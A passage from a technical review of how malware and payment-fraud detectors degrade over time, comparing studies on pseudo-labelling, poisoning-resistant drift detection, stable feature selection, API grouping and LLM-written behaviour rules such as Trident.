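The two studies are most comparable on Windows malware, where both used a random forest and the EMBER dataset. ADAPT made almost no difference there, while Minnei and colleagues' methods made detection worse. On Android malware, ADAPT greatly improved detection, but Minnei and colleagues' methods did not.

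The studies differed in how they chose pseudo-labels. Minnei and colleagues accepted a fixed share of the predictions in each batch, however uncertain some of them were. ADAPT accepts a prediction only if its confidence exceeds the threshold for its class. On the older Android data, the starting thresholds were 96% to 98% for a harmless label and 63% to 70% for a malware label. ADAPT then adjusts each threshold every month according to the model's average confidence in that class.

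The reasoning is that developers of harmless apps have no motive to make them look malicious, whereas attackers may make malware imitate harmless apps. A high threshold for harmless labels would help in the shop only if the detector's confidence were justified. The flagged frauds would pass even a 99.8% threshold.

Wrong labels also last for less time in ADAPT, because its published algorithm trains each month on the original labelled data and only the current month's pseudo-labels. Minnei and colleagues kept all earlier pseudo-labels. In the shop, ADAPT's practice would hold the estimate at 0.10%, which is still wrong, instead of letting it fall to 0.06%.

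ADAPT also trains on artificial cases, some made by replacing a few of a program's feature values and others by blending two programs. The blending technique, called mixup, makes a model less overconfident. When Alam and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, F1 on six months of Android data fell by at most four points, so no single part accounts for the gains.

On most datasets, the researchers also used labels to choose ADAPT's settings. They tried 200 combinations for each model on a labelled validation period, which was six months long for the Android data. For EMBER they reused settings from another Windows dataset, and the gains on EMBER were small. A bank using the method would need a similar period of reliably labelled data, and the chosen settings might not suit the next kind of fraud.

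The studies also measured success differently. Minnei and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate, whereas Alam and colleagues used ordinary F1 without fixing it. On the 2019–21 Android data, Alam and colleagues' random forest at first flagged only 0.14% of harmless apps but missed 79% of malware. Such a detector can improve its F1 just by flagging more apps, which would not improve its score at a fixed false-alarm rate. This could explain part of the random forest's gain, but not XGBoost's on the same data, where ADAPT reduced both false alarms and missed malware.

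A few true labels helped more than any of this. With 50 well-chosen labels a month, XGBoost reached an F1 of 81.3 on the 2019–21 Android data and 88.7 on the older data. Adding ADAPT raised these only to 81.7 and 89.4. Retraining with all true labels had given just 68.3 in the main experiment, which makes the 81.3 oddly high and means the two experiments are not directly comparable. But choosing the 50 labels at random gave only 62.5, which suggests that the choice of cases mattered a great deal.

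Minnei and colleagues likewise found that pseudo-labels helped when the detector retrained on analysts' labels before generating its own. The benefit was greatest when analysts labelled less than 2% of the cases. For a fraud team, pseudo-labels therefore make more sense as a supplement to human labels than as a substitute while the team waits for them.

### Are old detectors easier to evade?

An outdated detector makes more mistakes on ordinary cases and may also be easier to fool on purpose. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested this on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It trained some detectors on a single year and tested them on apps from later years, and it retrained others on all the data up to a given year.

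The researchers simulated evasion by training a simple stand-in model on the same data as each detector. They calculated small changes to an app's features that should mislead the stand-in, then tried the changed features on that detector. They limited how many features could change and ruled out impossible values, such as a negative count.

The single-year detectors lost more accuracy on the altered apps as the gap between training and testing grew. The correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the type of features and whether the apps had run on real or simulated phones. Retraining on all past data reduced the loss, but some remained when the gap was long. The study suggests that old apps make the detector more stable but limit how well it adapts to new ones, as in the pooled data from the shop.

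Old detectors also do worse on unaltered apps, so evasion doesn't explain all of this loss. In several cases accuracy fell faster on altered apps, especially for detectors trained on the earliest years with features read from the app's file. Only detectors trained on those years can have the longest gaps between training and testing, so the effect of age is hard to separate from any peculiarity of the early data.

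The attacks also changed lists of features and did not produce working apps. One of the two attack methods was almost useless because the rules against impossible values removed most of its changes. The other reversed about a fifth of correct decisions based on features from the app's file, but only 0.2% to 0.3% of those based on what the app did when it ran. The study therefore supports regular updating, but it does not show how much easier an old detector would be for a real attacker to fool.

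### When attackers supply the new data

If a detector learns from new cases, attackers can also influence it by inserting cases meant to mislead its next update, which researchers call poisoning. Korycki and Krawczyk describe three kinds of harm. False cases can make a detector adapt when nothing has really changed, and they can slow or cancel its adaptation to a real change. They can also look unusual enough to take up analysts' limited time, even if the analysts recognise them as false.

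The way a team updates its detector affects how many false cases an attacker needs to poison it. Suppose that, before the fraudsters move to recognised devices, an attacker adds payments from unrecognised devices that the shop will label as honest. If the shop trains on one month of data, about 730 of these payments bring the fraud rate among unflagged payments below 5%, and the detector stops sending them to reviewers. If it trains on ten months, the attacker needs about ten times as many. A shorter training window therefore adapts faster to real changes but is easier to poison. With pseudo-labelling, the attacker needs only a confident mistake by the detector, not a false label from a human.

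Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish scattered false cases from groups of them that resemble a real new pattern. The groups are more dangerous because a filter for odd individual cases will not catch them.

One proposed drift detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reproduce the cases and labels it receives. The detector tracks the network's errors from batch to batch and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to forecast the new one. To resist poisoning, it limits the influence of extreme cases on training and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

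The researchers tested it on 12 data streams, including network attacks, sensor readings and artificial data. In one experiment, they gave random wrong labels to 5% to 25% of cases. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 cases each. Their method ranked first on every stream in both experiments, ahead of five established drift detectors.

The ranking is easier to interpret than the scores. Korycki and Krawczyk define their measure as the share of performance lost, so lower should be better, yet they treat higher scores as better. Their formula for averaging over the five levels of attack they used cannot produce a score above 0.2, but they report scores of up to 0.95. They therefore cannot have calculated these scores with the definition they published.

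Random wrong labels are also a mild test, since a real attacker would choose which cases to falsify. The defence relies on false cases being a small part of the data, while a genuine change becomes more common. But in payment fraud the genuine change is small too. When the fraudsters moved to recognised devices, only 60 payments in 10,000 were different, far fewer than the 500 wrong labels in the mildest of these tests. A system that plays down small groups of unusual cases could therefore ignore the frauds it needs to learn from.

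## Can features be chosen that keep their meaning longer?

Besides retraining a detector after a feature's meaning has changed, a team can look for features that attackers find too expensive to change. In the invented shop, a copied fingerprint cost $50, so fraudsters bought one when the recognised-device flag was worth $70 to them but not when it was worth $37. This suggests that a feature should keep its meaning while the honest-looking value costs an attacker more than it gains him, or while the crime cannot succeed without the behaviour that reveals it.

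The gain is the increase in the attacker's chance of success, multiplied by the amount he hopes to steal. Suppose a year-old account raises a fraudster's chance of getting a payment through from 20% to 70%, and keeping an account open for a year costs him $60. The gain is $50 for a theft of $100, which is too little to justify the wait, but $500 for a theft of $1,000, so he will wait for the larger theft. Account age could therefore keep its meaning for small thefts but not for large ones.

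### Four features under the cost test

Spelling mistakes fail on both counts as a feature, because a language model can remove them at almost no cost and phishing works without them. Phishers would probably want correct spelling even if no filter checked for errors, because it makes the message more believable.

Account age works better against criminals who open their own accounts, since they cannot pay to shorten the wait. But a fraudster can open hundreds of accounts on the same day and let them age together. A fraudster who steals an old account pays only for the login details, and in a scam the victim provides the old account for free.

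How hard a device's identity is to fake depends on how the shop recognises the device. A device fingerprint is fairly cheap to copy, while a secret key that never leaves a chip in the customer's phone is much harder to steal. However, an attacker needs only the cheapest way in, so if stealing the key costs $5,000 but talking a customer into paying takes $30 of a caller's time, the fraud costs the attacker only $30.

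The destination of the money is the strongest of the four. A thief can write perfect English and use the customer's own phone, but a fraudulent bank transfer earns him nothing unless the money reaches an account that he or an accomplice controls. The bank has no feature that records who controls an account, so it has to rely on signs, such as money arriving from many strangers and leaving within minutes. Criminals can weaken these signs by recruiting "money mules", people who let others move money through their accounts, because a mule's account may have years of ordinary use. They can also leave the money in the account longer, but that gives the bank more time to freeze it.

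This feature is less useful to an online shop. When a criminal pays with a stolen card, the money goes to the shop and he profits from the goods. In the discounted-goods scheme that UK Finance describes, even the goods go to an honest buyer, and the criminal's profit never appears in the shop's records.

These judgements come from reasoning about what each crime requires. The measurements below come from malware, where researchers can follow features for years.

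### Removing the features that vary most

The simplest approach is to drop unstable features. In *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*, Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues (2024) tried this on 137,500 Android apps from January 2017 to June 2022, a tenth of them malicious. They trained a linear detector on the first three years. For each group of features, they then calculated what share of the features found in early 2020 had never occurred in the training apps.

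Names chosen by app developers varied most. Of the names for activities, which are roughly an app's screens, 60% were new, compared with 47% to 54% for three other kinds of component, 34% for web addresses and none for Android system functions. When the researchers removed the four groups of component names and retrained the detector, its alarms were about as reliable as before, but it caught less malware in all nine test quarters.

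They explain that malware authors reuse parts of older programs. A component name that identified a malware family in 2019 may still identify it in 2021, even if many new names have appeared. Their measure counts new features, not old features whose meaning has changed. System functions scored zero, although Android changed which apps call getDeviceId by phasing it out.

The researchers recommend giving variable features less weight instead of removing them. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, had already done this with a linear detector trained on apps from 2014. Their measure, T-stability, multiplies a feature's weight by the monthly change in the share of malware that has it. The detector gave the address www.google.com a weight of −0.44, so apps containing it were more likely to be classed as harmless. The share of malware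 containing that address rose by about 4.9 percentage points a month, so this feature alone lowered malware's average score by 0.021 a month.

About 100 of the 465,608 features accounted for most of the expected decline. Angioni and colleagues capped the weights of those 100 and tested the detector on apps from 2015 and 2016. The ordinary detector caught 76.4% of malware at first, but only 28.8% in month 16 and 45.3% in month 21. With a tight cap, the detector started below 70%, then mostly stayed between 50% and 60% before falling to 35.8% near the end. When the researchers limited false alarms to 5%, the capped detectors overtook the ordinary one around the tenth month. A team that retrains every few months would therefore accept a lower initial detection rate for little benefit.

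Angioni and colleagues infer that malware authors were adding common web addresses to look harmless. Such addresses would clearly fail the cost test, because adding one to an app takes almost no effort. But the increase could also come from advertising code that contacts Google, and T-stability cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Grouping functions that do the same job

The spyware XLoader shows why a detector might need broader features. One version sent stolen data to the spyware's operators with an ordinary web request, a later one used a plain network connection, and a third used an encrypted connection. If a detector has a separate feature for each system function, its features don't link the three methods, even though they do the same job and need the same permission to use the internet.

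*Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced APIGraph, a system for finding such similarities. It uses Android's official documentation to identify which permissions each function needs, which errors it can produce and which other functions it resembles or replaces. It turns these links into a list of numbers for each function, so that functions with similar links get similar numbers, and uses the numbers to sort the functions into 2,000 groups. The detector records which groups an app uses. *MaMaDroid* had earlier grouped functions by software package, which would separate XLoader's three methods because they come from different packages.

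The researchers trained four detectors on each year's apps and tested them on the next year's, using 322,594 apps from 2012 to 2018. APIGraph improved all four, raising average F1 from 0.73 to 0.88 for DroidEvolver and from 0.75 to 0.87 for Drebin, a widely used linear detector. In another test, where the researchers retrained each detector whenever its F1 fell below 0.8, APIGraph reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 96%. A follow-up, *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022), extended the evaluation to Windows, with five detectors and nearly 340,000 samples.

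APIGraph helped less in an independent test. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, also trained a neural network on Drebin's features from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015. APIGraph raised F1 from 0.859 to 0.868, while the original study reported a rise from 0.829 to 0.878. By 2018 it made no difference. The two studies calculated F1 differently and used different apps. Zhang and colleagues counted an app as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, whereas Zheng and colleagues required only five. APIGraph may therefore help mainly with malware that is easy to recognise.

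Grouping can also throw away information. Suppose 20% of malware and 2% of harmless apps use one function, while 30% of each use another that does the same job, and no app uses both. The first function has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the detector records only whether an app uses either function, the figures become 50% of malware and 32% of harmless apps, and the ratio drops to about 1.6.

*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses behaviours that people can name, such as "remote control" and "stealthy download". Like the drift detector CADE, it compresses each program's features into a few numbers, but some of these numbers stand for the named behaviours. If a classifier gives noticeably different verdicts on the original program and the version reconstructed from the numbers, the system treats the program as drifting and sends it to an analyst. The analyst can correct both the label and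 the list of behaviours, and the system retrains on both corrections.

DREAM mainly addresses new malware families. He et al. tested it with two datasets and three classifiers, and report an F1 168% higher than with ordinary retraining when analysts examined ten programs, but only 6% higher when they examined 100. Since F1 cannot exceed one, ordinary retraining must have scored below 0.38 in the first case. Behaviour labels therefore helped most when there were few newly examined programs to learn from. The results do not establish that the behaviours kept their meaning, because analysts could revise them along the way.

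### Rules about what a program does

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) combine behaviour with a language model. They used sandbox reports on about 91,000 Windows programs. A sandbox is an isolated computer that runs a program and records what it does, such as which files it creates. The team trained on reports dated up to September 2019 and tested on those from the following 12 months.

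Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 detection rules from the reports on 4,307 malicious programs. The researchers discarded rules that did not run properly or that flagged any of 7,006 harmless programs, which left 8,648. They then grouped similar rules. A program that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malicious. The language model classifies the rest. Trident takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model and an ordinary detector that uses static features.

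| Detector | Malware caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Static features, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static features, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behaviour rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with the language model for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

These averages do not show how the detectors' performance changed over the year. The static detector's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's ended where it had started. In October 2019, the static detector missed 3.6% of malware from families in its training data, rising to 15.3% by September 2020. The miss rate for the rules with the language model fell from 5.4% to 3.4%. New families cannot explain that difference, so it is good evidence that, within known families, behaviour stayed useful for detection longer than static features did.

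Behavioural data alone did not keep a detector's performance steady. Neurlux, an older neural network that Saul and colleagues trained on the same reports, got worse during the year. They suggest that a language model avoids some accidental patterns because it has learned what things are for. In one earlier collection of sandbox reports, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware, and an ordinary model would have learned to treat it as a warning sign.

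Gemini might have seen the test programs during training, since the dataset was several years old. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with malware from 2026, writing rules from 4,307 programs and testing them on 589 others. The rules caught 93.9%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the earlier result. However, the researchers do not say whether the test programs were newer than those used to write the rules, so the experiment does not test again how well the rules work on newer malware.

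Saul and colleagues' explanation for the rules' durability resembles the cost test. Malware authors can easily add dummy code to a file, but finding a new way to survive a restart or hide other files takes more work. An easier way to evade the rules is to hide the malicious behaviour from the sandbox, since it only has to happen on the victim's computer. Some malware detects sandboxes and does nothing there, and the programs that the rules missed had much shorter reports than the ones they caught.

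### Training for relations that hold across periods

Instead of choosing features by hand, a team can train a model to prefer patterns that held throughout its training data. Zheng and colleagues do this by dividing the training apps into months. A neural network turns an app's features x into a new set of numbers, φ(x), and the goal is that for any two months e and e′

E[y | φ(x), e] = E[y | φ(x), e′]

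Here y is 1 for malware and 0 for harmless apps, so each side is the chance of malware given φ(x). The condition therefore requires φ(x) to keep its meaning from month to month.

In the first stage of training, the network learns to separate malware from harmless apps within each month, using several reference points per class because malware families differ so much. The second stage adds a penalty based on how sharply each month's error would change if all the network's scores were scaled up or down. If larger scores would reduce the error in one month and smaller scores would reduce it in another, the same score means different things in the two months, and the penalty rises.

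Zheng and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps up to June 2025. The table gives F1 for their method and for a linear detector with Angioni and colleagues' capped weights.

| Test year | Neural network | With training across months | Linear detector | With capped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.858 | 0.824 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.794 | 0.724 | 0.718 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
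| 2025 | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.595 | 0.636 |

Training across months helped most in the first few years, but by 2021 the much simpler cap on a linear detector performed as well. The cap showed no net benefit here until 2019, a far longer delay than the ten months in the original study, so no particular delay can be relied on.

The penalty explains only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers removed it but kept the reference points in both stages, F1 fell from 0.928 to 0.913 in 2015 and rose from 0.717 to 0.720 in 2021. Most of the gain seems to come from representing different malware families better.

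The method also reduced the updates needed between 2015 and 2021 from 65 to 38, each using 100 new labels. But the researchers triggered an update whenever the true F1 fell below 0.9, and a team would need labels for a whole month's apps to calculate that score.

The two studies seem to conflict on which features last. Angioni and colleagues' list of unstable features includes listening for the signals Android sends when someone installs an app or unlocks the phone, because the share of malware doing so was falling by about three percentage points a month. Zheng and colleagues found that their network emphasised signals from app installation and user activity, which they regard as lasting signs of malicious intent. Both could be right. If the share of malware with a feature falls from 60% to 30% while the share of harmless apps with it stays at 3%, the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 10,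 which is still strong evidence.

### Why a stable past is not enough

Zheng and colleagues exclude adversarial drift from their study, so their definitions are meant only for changes that malware authors make without knowing how the detector works. They call a feature stable if its overall frequency stays close to its level in training, and "temporally invariant" if its frequency also keeps differing enough between malware and harmless apps. The recognised-device flag could meet both conditions after the fraudsters changed tactics, because its overall frequency barely changed and it was still more common among honest payments than among frauds.

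A deeper problem is that past data may come from a time when attackers had no reason to change the feature. Suppose a shop discovers that half of all frauds, but only 5% of honest payments, happen within 30 seconds of the customer choosing a product. The pattern has held for five years, but the shop has never used it to detect fraud. A method that favors stable relations would give this feature a large weight. Once the shop starts reviewing fast payments, a fraudster only has to wait half a minute to avoid review. The shop could not have predicted this from its five years of data, because fraudsters gained nothing by waiting during that time.

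A feature that detectors relied on throughout those five years would be a safer choice, because attackers had a reason to change it and apparently found that too difficult or expensive. Even such a feature can lose its meaning if changing it becomes cheaper, as happened when certificates became free. Keeping a feature out of the detector's decisions may delay attackers in discovering it, but then nobody learns whether it would stay reliable once used.

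### What lasting features cost

Features that keep their meaning longer can take more time to compute. A sandbox may need five minutes or more for each program, while an online shop has about a second to approve a payment. A bank could hold a suspicious transfer while it investigates, but this would also delay honest customers.

Features that keep their meaning longer can also be more intrusive. To follow money beyond the first account, banks have to share records about the people who receive and pass on payments, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A key stored in a phone protects only customers who own a suitable phone, so the bank has to decide how to treat everyone else.

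Finally, honest users can change what a behaviour indicates. If companies install remote-support tools for staff who work at home, "remote control" still describes the behaviour correctly but becomes weaker evidence of malware. Shopping agents could similarly make automated payments weaker evidence of fraud.

Trident's rules may have had this problem. The researchers discarded every rule that flagged a harmless program from the training month. Over the following year, the remaining rules alone flagged an average of 1.6% of harmless programs, and up to 3.5% in a single month. Some of these false alarms would have occurred even if harmless software had stayed the same, since a rule can pass a check on 7,006 programs by chance.
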